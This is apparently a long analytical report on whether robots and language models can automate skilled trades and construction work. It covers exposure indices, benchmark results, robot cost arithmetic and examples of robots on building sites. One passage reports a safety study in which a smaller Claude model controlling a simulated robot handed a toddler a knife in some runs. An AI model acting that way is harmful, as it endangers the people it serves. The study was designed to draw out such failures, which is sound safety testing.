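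To compare robotics with AI, the researchers matched their scores to Felten's language-model scores for 682 occupations and averaged both within 22 job families. These are eight of them:

| Job family | Robotics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and material moving | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | +0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | +0.92 | −0.84 |
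| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Business and financial | −1.03 | +1.19 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | +1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | +1.39 |

Of the 22 occupational families, construction was the most exposed to robotics and the least exposed to AI. The two rankings were nearly the reverse of each other, with a rank correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect reversal.

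That number partly reflects how the scores are built. Both are weighted averages over the same 52 abilities, so an occupation that puts more weight on physical abilities has to put less on mental ones. Sartor and colleagues also built a crude version of their index that gave 1 to the 19 physical and movement abilities and 0 to the rest, without using a list of robot capabilities or a language model. It ranked occupations in nearly the same order as the full index, with a correlation of 0.93, so the robotics ranking is mostly a ranking of how physical each job is.

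The family averages also don't show how the trades score separately. The +1.12 for construction and extraction covers much more than the trades, so it is not an electrician's score. An occupation that needs both skilled hands and a good deal of reading and reasoning will tend to score nearer the middle than one that is almost entirely physical.

### How well language models do the trades' paperwork

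Exposure scores rest on judgments of what AI should be able to do, but Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked workers to judge its actual output. They had GPT-4 pick out the O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote realistic examples of more than 6,000 of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without editing.

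On the tasks that passed GPT-4's screen, workers accepted 68.4% of the models' answers in construction and 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, against 55.6% in computer and mathematical occupations and 49.8% in law. These results give no sign that a builder's paperwork is unusually hard for AI, though the construction figure rests on only 665 ratings, compared with 5,755 for computing.

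The trades have far fewer tasks of this kind. Sartor and colleagues multiplied the share of tasks that passed the screen by the share of answers that workers accepted. By this measure, language models acceptably complete about 12% of all tasks in construction and extraction and 52% in computer and mathematical occupations. Nearly all the difference comes from the share of tasks that passed the screen, which varied fivefold between job families.

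The 12% is an average over models released from 2023 to 2025, so it understates what the best current models can do. Workers accepted about 70% of the best models' answers by the third quarter of 2025, compared with 60% across the whole pool. If progress continues at the same rate, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. But a little under a fifth of construction tasks passed the screen (12% divided by the 68.4% acceptance rate), so even a model that never failed could raise the construction figure only to that level, whereas in computing it could raise the figure from 52% to over 90%.

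In some respects 12% is too high. Many of the tasks are only partly text-based, and workers rated only the written part. The researchers also put all the necessary information into the prompt. An electrician who wants a language model to write a price quote first has to visit the house, find out what is behind the walls and describe it.

### Why a high robotics score fits with slow automation

Construction's robotics score of +1.12 doesn't contradict the theories that the trades will be automated last, because the score leaves out practical difficulties. Sartor and colleagues told the language model to assume that the robot already had the capability in question, and to ignore cost, reliability and whether present-day robots could match people. Dexterous handling of objects therefore gets the full mark of 1 for its relation to finger dexterity, however far off robots with that capability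 may be.

The score shows where robots would have the most to do if they became as capable as their developers hope. A perfect robot body would be very useful on a building site but of little use to a lawyer. Sartor and colleagues therefore call their measure an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. The term is a little loose, because a standardised score only ranks an occupation relative to others and can't be turned into a maximum share of tasks. Some trades look quite different when judged by what robots can do today. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) puts general repair among the jobs that are not highly exposed.

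The index also adds capabilities together, while a real job usually needs several at once. To start a nut behind an engine, a robot has to reach the place, grip the nut and feel the thread, and it can't do the job without all three. When Sartor and colleagues removed each of the 16 capabilities from the index in turn, removing touch and force sensing changed the ranking least, moving the average occupation by only 0.4 percentile points. Yet a missing sense of touch is Brooks's main reason for doubting that robots will soon do skilled manual work. Even if the index is right about which jobs are physical, it may be no guide to which of them will be automated first.

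### An index that starts from Moravec's paradox

Schaal's 2025 index puts construction at the opposite end, among the least exposed kinds of work. Schaal tried to score the obstacles that Sartor and colleagues assume away. Three language models rated each O\*NET task from 0 to 2 on four factors, with 2 always meaning easiest to automate:

- how much trained workers differ in performance, which stands in for Erdil's argument about evolution;
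- how many digital examples of the task exist;
- how little tacit knowledge it requires;
- how small an advantage the human brain has over neural networks, for instance in combining sight and touch.

A task's score is the average of its four ratings, so a hypothetical plumbing repair rated 1, 1, 0 and 0 would score 0.5 out of 2. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation count double in that occupation's score. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were among the most exposed occupations. Riggers, quarry rock splitters, and power line installers and repairers were among the least exposed.

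Schaal's question is closer to the one someone choosing a career would ask, because it includes what makes a task hard. But the instructions to the models partly determined the result for the trades. Schaal used repairing plumbing in homes as the example of a 0 for the brain's advantage, adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound as the example of a 0 for digital data, and debugging software as an example of a 2. Schaal told the models not to rely too heavily on the examples, and concedes that the examples may have raised the scores for software. They may also have lowered the scores for manual work.

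Schaal also treats a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou's scores as reassuring. But Eloundou rated what language models could speed up, while Schaal wanted to measure what would be hard for any AI, regardless of current technology. The correlation may only mean that both sets of scores separate desk work from manual work.

### Weak points in the scores

Language models supplied most of the ratings behind the newer scores, so it matters how well they judge work. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 set-ups of language models as judges with 45,796 ratings from Mertens and colleagues' ongoing survey, using 4,501 of those ratings for the final test. When workers preferred one of two answers, most of the set-ups picked the same one at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the share of answers the set-ups called acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%,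 while workers called 61.1% acceptable.

Even the 60% is unimpressive, because a simple statistical model that was trained on the workers' ratings and used only which words an answer contained did almost as well as the best judge.

Sartor and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small check of their own, although the task was to rate how robot capabilities relate to human abilities, not to rate an AI's answers. Seven people rated 50 of the 832 pairs. They ranked the pairs in much the same order as the language model had (rank correlation 0.81) but rated 82% of them higher than it did. The researchers conclude that their index is good for ranking occupations but shouldn't be used as an absolute level.

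They also repeated the ratings with a second language model. The two sets of ratings correlated only moderately on individual pairs (0.81) and almost perfectly on occupations (0.98). But a crude split between physical and mental abilities produces nearly the same ranking of occupations, so changing the model was unlikely to alter it much. The check is therefore better evidence that the language model's ratings hardly affect the ranking than that the ratings are right.

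The same doubt applies to the 12% for construction, because GPT-4 selected which tasks to test. Its selection is broadly plausible, since a language model can't do physical work such as pouring concrete, but a somewhat stricter or looser screen could change the figure considerably.

Scoring abilities instead of whole jobs causes different errors. Airline pilots rank 14th of 774 occupations on the robotics index, just below people who clean vehicles, because flying relies heavily on spatial orientation and depth perception. The index leaves out the rules on who may fly a plane and what passengers would accept. It also leaves out similar constraints on the trades, such as licences and inspections. Nor does it separate robots that replace an electrician from robots that carry the cable.

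These scores leave out cost, which matters especially in the trades. Suppose a robot costs $200,000 and lasts five years, or $40,000 a year, ignoring repairs and electricity. A factory that uses it for 4,000 hours a year to weld the same part pays $10 an hour, while a repair firm that can use it for only 100 hours a year, because every job is different and the robot can do just one kind, pays $400 an hour. Both tasks could have the same exposure score. Sartor and colleagues cite Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who found that at current costs only a minority of the tasks exposed to AI that interprets images would be worth automating.

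## What robots can do in tests, and what they cost

Before buying a robot, a contractor would want to know whether it can finish the job and what the work would cost, but exposure scores mostly leave out both. Tests of robots on particular tasks give some evidence of what they can do, and some published cost figures are now available.

### What robots could do at the start of 2026

For Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed what robots could do by February without a person controlling them. They judged the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, on its success rate, speed, cost and transfer, which is a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. They left out most of the robots in factories, because those follow a script. Each task got one of five levels:

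1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task for real, but only in a few places or within narrow limits.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, safely and well enough to be worth paying for.

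| Task | Level | Best success rates | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | 1 | Nobody has attempted the whole task | Unknown |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | 2 | 100% for rigid plugs in open ports | 27 seconds per plug |
| Inserting small objects precisely | 2 | 83% for threading shoelaces | 3 to 5 times slower than a person |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | 3 | 95% | About 4 times slower |
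| Picking varied items in a warehouse | 5 | Over 99% | Close to a person's |

The cable task is the closest to an electrician's work. Rivière and Denain chose the inside of a PC case because it is cramped and hard to see into, and no robot had tried the full task. The 100% result came from plugs without floppy cables, in ports that were easy to reach. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. That is more impressive because a cable twists and sags as the robot moves it, but a battery factory can put every pack in the same position.

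In the best furniture demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence could unlock a door with a key, but took about five times as long as a person. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on that lock.

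Robots do much better at warehouse picking. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, moves books, bottles and bags of sweets in and out of storage, and calls for a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9% of the time.

The parcel-sorting entry is already out of date. In September, *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reported that Robotera's robots had reached 1,200 items an hour in a working logistics centre, about a skilled worker's pace. They had started at around 100 an hour and took half a year of adjustments to reach that speed.

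### Why transfer matters more to a plumber than to a warehouse

Rivière and Denain concluded that the main bottleneck was getting robots to transfer their skills to new objects and places. Most of the robots in their review had practised one task in one place, and few developers had shown whether their robot could handle a different lock or shoe. This hardly matters in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange the shelves to suit the robot and leave them that way. But a plumber may visit four kitchens in a day, each with different pipes and cupboards, and nobody will rebuild their kitchen to suit a robot.

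Suppose a robot needs nine hours of demonstrations for every new setting. In a warehouse that runs the robot for 6,000 hours a year, the demonstrations would equal about 0.15% of the first year's working time. For a two-hour plumbing visit, they would take more than four times as long as the job.

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks that robots of the time couldn't do, such as going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company trained its robot foundation model further on recordings of each task, usually less than nine hours per task. The robots managed the hardest task in three of the five events and the second-hardest in the other two. The hardest tasks in those two events were physically impossible for the robot,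 because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

On average the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the task. The company gave the same practice to an ordinary model for images and text, which had never learned to control a robot. That model never succeeded and got 9% of the way on average. Broad training on robot data therefore taught the foundation model something that carried over to new tasks, though it still needed hours of practice on each one. The company didn't show the robot opening any other locks.

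Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers. He had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, which these robots lacked. This only partly counts against Brooks's argument that robots can't learn dexterity without touch, because people trained these robots by steering them through the task, so the recordings included motor commands that ordinary video lacks. The robots' 52% success rate would also be too low for a working plumber.

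Averages like this depend a lot on which tasks are chosen and how much the robot has practised them. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a much worse figure from Stanford's AI Index. Neither figure reliably predicts how a robot would do in an unfamiliar house.

### General-purpose models in control of robots

Language models might avoid the transfer problem, because they already contain some information about most objects and most jobs. Experiments with them are also relevant to the argument that a generally intelligent AI would soon learn manual skills.

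In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to use a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts had tried the same task in August 2025, one of them with help from an earlier Claude model. Both teams finished four of the programming tasks, such as connecting to the dog's camera. The team with Claude took 181 minutes to do these, and the team without it took 361. Opus 4.7 did them alone in under ten minutes.

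But Opus 4.7 couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, then failed to correct its course. Programs written by the human teams had failed at this too, although people could do it with a hand controller after some practice. The model set up the robot very quickly but did poorly when it had to watch an object move and respond to it.

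*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported broader tests of language models from several companies, mostly in simulation. In one test, each model saw camera images of a kitchen and chose every movement of a robot arm. The best model completed 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, and many completed none. The models did far better when they supervised a robot foundation model that handled the movements, but the two together usually did worse than the foundation model alone. The strongest language models helped overall only on tasks that the foundation model couldn't do alone.

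No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up after a fall. The models were also too slow to control a legged robot's joints in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. They produced one every two and a half to five seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model generated its next command.

The 5.5% figure was out of date within about two months. In September, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, could choose a robot arm's movements itself and do well across a whole benchmark, although not every leading model could. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) evaluated Astra on five benchmarks with general-purpose tools and no robot-specific model. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra beat existing methods by wide margins at handling objects and navigation, though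 its success varied greatly from task to task.

The most interesting result for the trades concerns transfer. *Harness VLA* (2026) used language models to plan household tasks in simulation while a robot foundation model made the movements. These are the success rates on tasks with several steps:

| Planner | Tasks included in training | Tasks not included in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 13.8% |
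| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.8% | 42.5% |

Success collapsed on unfamiliar tasks with the two older planners but hardly changed with Astra. Astra was the worst of the three on familiar tasks, and its results on this benchmark, including single-step tasks, come from only 250 attempts. Even so, this is good evidence that the bottleneck Rivière and Denain described in February has begun to ease. It also supports the idea that general ability brings some manual skill, provided that OpenAI didn't train Astra on a lot of robot recordings.

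Robots still have trouble handling real objects. A November pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) let Astra write its own program for driving a two-armed robot. Astra chose one to three seconds of movement at a time, using new camera images for each choice. It planned well, but models built for robots carried out the movements better. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that performance improved substantially when Astra checked each movement proposed by a robot foundation model before the arm made it. But frequent checks use a lot of computation, which adds to the cost of every job.

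Models can also misread what is in front of them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions. In the simulation, Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use. But a model could similarly answer every question about wiring rules correctly and still mistake one cable for another.

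### How much physical work robots can do

Most of these benchmarks involve kitchens and tabletops. Anthropic tried to cover the whole US economy in *What work can robots do?*, which came out on 30 September 2026. The study assessed about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. It counted any autonomous machine that senses and acts as a robot, so self-driving cars are included, and it sorted physical tasks into four categories according to where today's robots can do them:

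- nowhere, because robots can't do the task even in a highly controlled place;
- only in places built for robots, such as an assembly line;
- also in orderly places where people work too, such as a warehouse;
- even in places that change unpredictably, such as a street.

A welding robot on a car assembly line belongs in the second category. A robot that could replace a plumber would need to be in the fourth, because an occupied house is more like a street than a factory.

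Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. Robots can do 74% of that, or 34% of all working time, but these figures include work they can do only in favourable settings. Driving and warehouse jobs were highly exposed, but today's robots could do little general repair work in any setting.

Anthropic also compared the cost of a robot with the cost of a person doing the same amount of work. The robot's annual cost included purchase, installation, maintenance, power and human supervision (中村, 2026, *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, in Japanese). Robots were no more expensive than a worker for just 0.3% of job tasks, less than a hundredth of the work they can do.

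Robots can do 97% of the tasks in packing, one of the jobs where they already compete with workers on cost. Welding shows why that share is low in other jobs. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Anthropic estimated that automating all of this work would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

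Welding robots are improving more at welding itself than at the rest of a welder's job. Climate Control News' *Robotic welding gets intelligent* (2026) reports that in October the manufacturer ESAB announced a robot that finds the joints with cameras and lasers and sets its own path. ESAB is aiming it at small, varied batches, for which programming a robot by hand would take too long. If it works as advertised, it will make the welding itself much cheaper to automate. A person still has to clamp the parts to the table, and the robot can't do jobs that require climbing a ladder.

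The 0.3% is a rough estimate. Anthropic used Claude to estimate how long tasks take, which ones robots can do and what the robots would cost, sometimes by analogy with similar work. Lyu and Thompson's results suggest that language models estimate absolute levels poorly even when they get the order roughly right. The figure is also sensitive to small errors. According to 최, a 20% fall in robot prices would raise it to 0.8%, so if actual prices are that far below the estimates, the true share is more than double the published one, though still very small.

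The study also found that, over 50 years, wages and employment fell more in the jobs most exposed to robots than in other jobs. This makes the index more credible than one that hasn't been checked against past data, but it doesn't show that robots caused the declines, because many of those jobs were in factories, which also lost work to imports.

### What a repair robot would have to cost

Published estimates of a robot's cost range from $2 to more than $35 an hour. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, written with the investor Navin Chaddha, Minevich (2026) points out that the $2 estimate leaves out the price of the robot. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how many hours the robot works and how much it does in that time.

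Agility Robotics had to disclose unusually detailed costs for its humanoid robot, Digit, before going public. The next version costs about $200,000 to buy and $20,000 to install, then $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, 虎嗅网 reports. That comes to about $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. A warehouse would pay $40 an hour to run it for one shift (2,000 hours a year) and $20 an hour to run it for two. Agility assumes a worker costs about $30 an hour, so by its own figures Digit has to work nearly 2,700 hours a year to break even.

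This assumes that an hour of Digit's work is worth an hour of a person's. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's accounts, casts doubt on that. At a warehouse in Georgia, Digit moved 100,000 containers in about 17 months, or 196 a day, fewer than a person would normally move in a shift. The analysis estimates that if Digit does between a fifth and a fifteenth of a person's work per hour, each container costs 2.3 to 6.9 times as much to move as it would with a person. Those fractions are assumptions, and the daily average may understate the robot's speed because it includes the start-up period and any hours when Digit had nothing to do.

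Nobody sells a robot that does repair visits, but Digit's costs can show what one would have to achieve. The cost of getting one hour's worth of a person's work done is

*C* = (*P*/*L* + *M*) ÷ (*H* × *s*) + *h* × *w*

where

- *P* is the price of the robot, including installation, and *L* is its life in years;
- *M* is the yearly cost of software, maintenance and power;
- *H* is the number of hours a year that it spends on jobs;
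- *s* is its speed compared with a person's, so 0.5 means it takes twice as long;
- *h* is the time people spend helping it, or finishing what it couldn't, for each hour's worth of work;
- *w* is what a worker costs per hour.

The robot breaks even when *C* equals *w*.

Suppose the repair robot costs as much as Digit, lasts five years and spends 1,500 hours a year on jobs, with the rest of a normal working year lost to travel. Suppose also that it works at half a person's speed, in line with a JPMorgan estimate, cited by Minevich, that two humanoids do the work of one person. In a year it then does 750 hours' worth of a technician's work, so the machine costs $80,000 ÷ 750, or about $107, per hour's worth. If each hour's worth also takes 18 minutes of human help, and a repair technician costs $50 an hour including benefits, the help adds $15. The total is $122, nearly two and a half times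 the cost of the technician.

The table below changes one input at a time by a factor of two.

| Change | Cost of one hour's worth of work | Compared with the technician |
|---|---|---|
| None | $122 | 243% |
| Half the human help | $114 | 228% |
| Half the yearly upkeep | $98 | 195% |
| Half the price, or twice the life | $92 | 185% |
| Twice the hours on jobs | $68 | 137% |
| Twice the speed | $68 | 137% |
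| Twice the technician's cost, at $100 an hour | $137 | 137% |

Speed and hours matter more than price because they spread the machine's whole cost, including upkeep, over more work. Even if the robot in this example were free to buy and install, its upkeep and the human help would still come to $63, more than the technician costs. Doubling both its speed and its hours would cut the total cost to about $42, which is less than the technician costs.

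A warehouse can make up for a robot's slowness by running it at night. Rivière and Denain don't think slowness is the main obstacle to using robots, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. A repair robot can't make up the time that way, since few people want their boiler serviced at night. At half a person's speed, the robot in this example would need to spend about 4,600 hours a year on jobs to break even, or 88 hours a week, not counting travel.

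Human help looks unimportant in the table only because the example starts with so little of it. If a technician had to stand beside the robot for the whole visit, each hour's worth of work would take two hours of the technician's time and cost $100, not counting the robot. Even a free robot would then cost more than having the technician do the work alone. If one person watched ten such robots from an office, the help would cost $10.

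Failures have the same effect. If the robot finished 52% of its jobs, as Physical Intelligence's did in the Robot Olympics, a person would have to do the other 48%. Even if the robot needed no other help, it would save money only if it cost less than $26 for each hour's worth of work it attempted. The first number to look for is therefore a robot's success rate without help, and the second is how much work it does in a year. 虎嗅网 notes that no customer has yet published its spending, useful hours, human interventions and savings all for the same robots.

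### Whether it will take 40 years

Anthropic calculated that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, it will take 40 years for robots to become cost-competitive at 10% of job tasks. Prices would fall by roughly 70% over that time, so the calculation implies that a price drop of that size would make robots competitive at a tenth of tasks.

If robot prices fell by 10% a year, they would be 70% lower in about 12 years. At 20% a year, that would take between five and six years. Mass production could make prices fall this quickly. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year. At full capacity, the line would take less than three days to make as many full-size humanoids as the world bought in 2025, but its actual output may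 be far lower.

Some humanoid robots are already cheap. Rivière and Denain list the Unitree G1 at $13,500, 1X's Neo at $20,000 and Figure's robot at $130,000. Customers can also rent a Neo for $500 a month or a Digit for about $8,500 a month. If a Neo could do the repair visits in the example above at half a person's speed, with the same amount of help, the work would cost about $23 an hour and the technician's job would be at risk.

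But the Neo can't do repair visits. These prices are for different machines, so they don't show how fast the price of any one of them is falling. The cheap ones also do less. In one demonstration, a G1 watered plants by pouring more or less at random, sometimes onto the leaves. The purchase price is also only part of the cost, so taking 70% off the price of a Digit would cut its five-year cost by 35%, from $400,000 to $260,000.

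Faster progress in what robots can do is a better reason to doubt the 40-year projection. A robot that works twice as fast halves the machine cost of each job, even if its price stays the same. Robotera's robots became 12 times faster in half a year. If prices fell 3% a year, it would take about 80 years to save as much per item. The robots were doing a single repetitive task with engineers on hand, so other work won't improve as quickly, but a projection based on prices can still miss large savings from faster robots.

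By Anthropic's estimate, robots' abilities have also grown slowly, with about 2% of the remaining physical work coming within their reach each year. If that continued, the 26% of physical work now out of reach would shrink to about 21% in ten years. Progress in recent tests looks much faster. In July the best language model that Berman and colleagues tested could complete about one in twenty simple tasks with a robot arm, and by October another language model was beating models built for robots. But the two rates measure different things, and success on a benchmark is easier to improve than success at work. According to 中村, Anthropic also included scenarios with faster progress, while keeping wages and the content of jobs fixed.

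Forecasters who were wrong about robots nearly always expected them too soon. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of such forecasts. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

Forty years is still probably too long for packing and similar work, which robots can already do and only have to do faster or more cheaply. The figure isn't much use for general repair, because lower prices can't make a robot competitive at something it can't do. The timing there depends on when robots can reliably do repairs in unfamiliar places.

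### Why two studies of robots rank repair work so differently

Installation, maintenance and repair scored far above average on the robotics index of Sartor and colleagues, but Anthropic found that robots could do little general repair. Both studies, however, put drivers near the top.

The index and Anthropic differ over repair because the index scores the separate abilities a job uses, on the assumption that robots already have the matching capabilities, while Anthropic asked which whole tasks today's robots can do and in what settings. A much better robot hand would therefore not change the index's scores, but it could move many repair tasks out of Anthropic's lowest category at once.

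## Robots and AI in use on building sites, in factories and in garages

Contractors now use robots on building sites, but mostly for measuring and marking. In *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), a survey by the construction research company BuiltWorlds, 79% of contractors used robots to some degree, including 32% who had only tried one out. A further 19% used robots selectively and 16% used them regularly across projects, but none called them a standard part of operations. The most common uses were marking layouts (45%) and scanning finished work (35%), and no other use came above 6%. Only 16% of firms gave lower costs as a top reason for using robots.

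BuiltWorlds' surveys are a poor guide to how fast robot use is growing. The company compares its 79% with 29% a year earlier, but Construction Dive reported that 46% of firms in the company's 2025 survey were actively using robots, down from 65% the year before. Such large swings probably reflect changes in the questions or in who answered them.

### Five kinds of construction robot

Before anyone can build the inside walls of an office block, somebody has to mark their positions on the concrete floor. The FieldPrinter, a wheeled robot, reads the digital model of the building and prints the lines for every trade, replacing the tape measure, the chalk line and an electronic surveying instrument. According to Dusty Robotics' *The Floor Layout Robot That Prints Your Model on the Slab*, it has marked more than 300 million square feet in over 1,000 buildings. People still have to prepare and agree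 on the model, run the robot, and install everything the lines show. The company says the robot can mark a whole floor in hours, but in its own example two robots took a couple of days to mark 17,700 square feet, a job that would normally have taken weeks.

Layout suits a robot because the floor is flat and the building model specifies where each mark should go. Kremer's model also implies that builders would try robots first on early steps like this one.

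Finishing drywall (plasterboard) is harder. The company Canvas makes a worker-operated machine with a robot arm that sprays filler over the boards and sands it a day later, according to Walls & Ceilings. Mobility Engineering's *Drywall Finishing Robots Accelerate Construction Schedules* (2025) reports that this takes about two days instead of the usual five to seven. People still hang the boards. An earlier model was too bulky for many rooms, so customers could use it on only some of their walls, according to The Robot Report. The newer one is 30 inches wide.

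JLG, which makes lifting platforms, bought Canvas, a maker of drywall-finishing robots, in January 2026. Canvas had been developing its robots since 2017, but a JLG executive said in ENR's *JLG Acquire Canvas, Maker of Drywall-finishing Robotics Platform* that workers still did most drywall installation and finishing by hand.

Bricklaying robots have got further than drywall robots in the Netherlands and Britain. The Dutch company Monumental sends out teams of three robots, one to lay bricks and mortar and two to keep it supplied. By August 2026 it had more than 150 robots and had built over 100 homes, according to IO+'s *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (2026). Monumental works as a subcontractor and is paid for finished walls. At first its robots couldn't do corners, so it paid masons to do them and absorbed the cost. The robots can now do corners, but they have to stop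 for a mason to fit the lintel, the beam over a window or door. Fortune (2024) reported that masons also smoothed the mortar joints and installed the ties that hold the brickwork to the rest of the house.

The bricklaying robots were still slower than people in 2025. Fakti's *Robots are replacing bricklayers in the Netherlands* (2025) gives about 350 bricks a day for a robot and 600 for a bricklayer. A full-time operator would therefore have to run at least two robots to lay more bricks a day than a bricklayer. This comparison slightly favours bricklayers, because it leaves out the labourers who often fetch their materials. The company said it could make the robots faster, and these figures are more than a year old.

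Other bricklaying machines are still at the demonstration stage. The Australian company FBR reports that its Hadrian X put up the block walls of a Florida house, built as part of a demonstration programme, in a single shift with three operators.

Digging has come closest to working without an operator. Bedrock Robotics fits sensors and computers to ordinary excavators, and these machines have done paid work with nobody at the controls since mid-August 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*. Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) names three projects, including a water treatment plant in Nevada. A site manager sets the plan, and people organise access, coordinate the other vehicles and maintain the excavator, which stops if anyone comes too close. One customer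 has not yet tested it on trenches, which need a more exact shape than open earthworks.

Bedrock's announcement shows that customers will pay for the work, but not that it is cheaper, because it leaves out how much earth the machines move per hour and what that costs. Other manufacturers are further behind. MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* reports that Develon put an autonomous excavator on a live site for the first time in June.

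Solar farms offer better productivity figures. The robot Maximo works alongside technicians, lifting heavy solar panels and fixing them in place. Four Maximo robots installed 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield in California, and Robotics 24/7's *Maximo completes 100-megawatt robotic solar installation* reports that crews placed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. At that peak rate, installing the same number of panels would take little more than half the usual labour. AES, the energy company that developed Maximo, says that the robot automates the mechanical installation of panels, which leaves the wiring to people.

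AES described the project as the start of "sustained commercial production", according to CleanTechnica (2026). But AES also owned the solar farm, so the project is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unrelated builder would be. Oitzman reported that Maximo was building only about 15% of the farm's second phase. Better evidence may soon come from other companies. *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects* (Thibault, 2026) reports that the contractor MasTec plans to use systems from the start-up Gritt across its solar sites.

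Salar al Khafaji, Monumental's chief executive, divides house building into preparing the ground, putting up the shell and finishing the inside. He says in *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* (Wessling, 2026) that robots have made the most progress in preparing the ground and attracted the least interest for finishing the inside. Electricians and plumbers do most of their work inside. The robotics index of Sartor and colleagues also ranked operators of heavy machines above the trades, and that ranking matches what companies have managed to sell.

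Al Khafaji thinks construction robots in general are still in small pilots. Before one early job, Monumental learned that the bricks would be pitch black. Its vision model had been trained on red and other lighter bricks and couldn't recognise black ones, so engineers had to retrain it to handle a difference that a bricklayer would hardly have noticed.

### Factory robots and production workers

Factories provide the strongest evidence against the claim that manual work resists automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied how industrial robots affected employment and wages in 722 areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007. They couldn't simply compare areas that had more robots with areas that had fewer, because a booming factory may buy robots and hire people at the same time. They estimated each area's exposure in two steps instead:

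1. They measured how many robots per thousand workers each industry had added in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using them. A boom in one American town can't affect that number.
2. They averaged these numbers for each area, weighting each industry by the share of local workers it had employed before robots became common.

Suppose European carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries added none. An American area with 10% of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of two robots per thousand workers, and an area with 1% would have 0.2. If employment fell more in the first area, and nothing else explained the difference, robots would be the likely cause.

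Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If 60% of people work, there are about 1,670 people for every thousand workers, so a fall of 0.2 percentage points implies that each robot reduced employment by about three jobs. This estimate allows for the benefits to other areas from cheaper goods. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing and among manual workers with routine jobs such as assembly.

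Places with many car plants also had other problems. Acemoglu and Restrepo still found the effect after accounting for competition from Chinese imports, but carmakers used far more robots than most industries, so much of the evidence comes from a limited number of places.

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, reached a more favourable conclusion using data on industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots lowered prices and added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. They found no significant fall in total employment, although the share of hours worked by low-skilled people fell.

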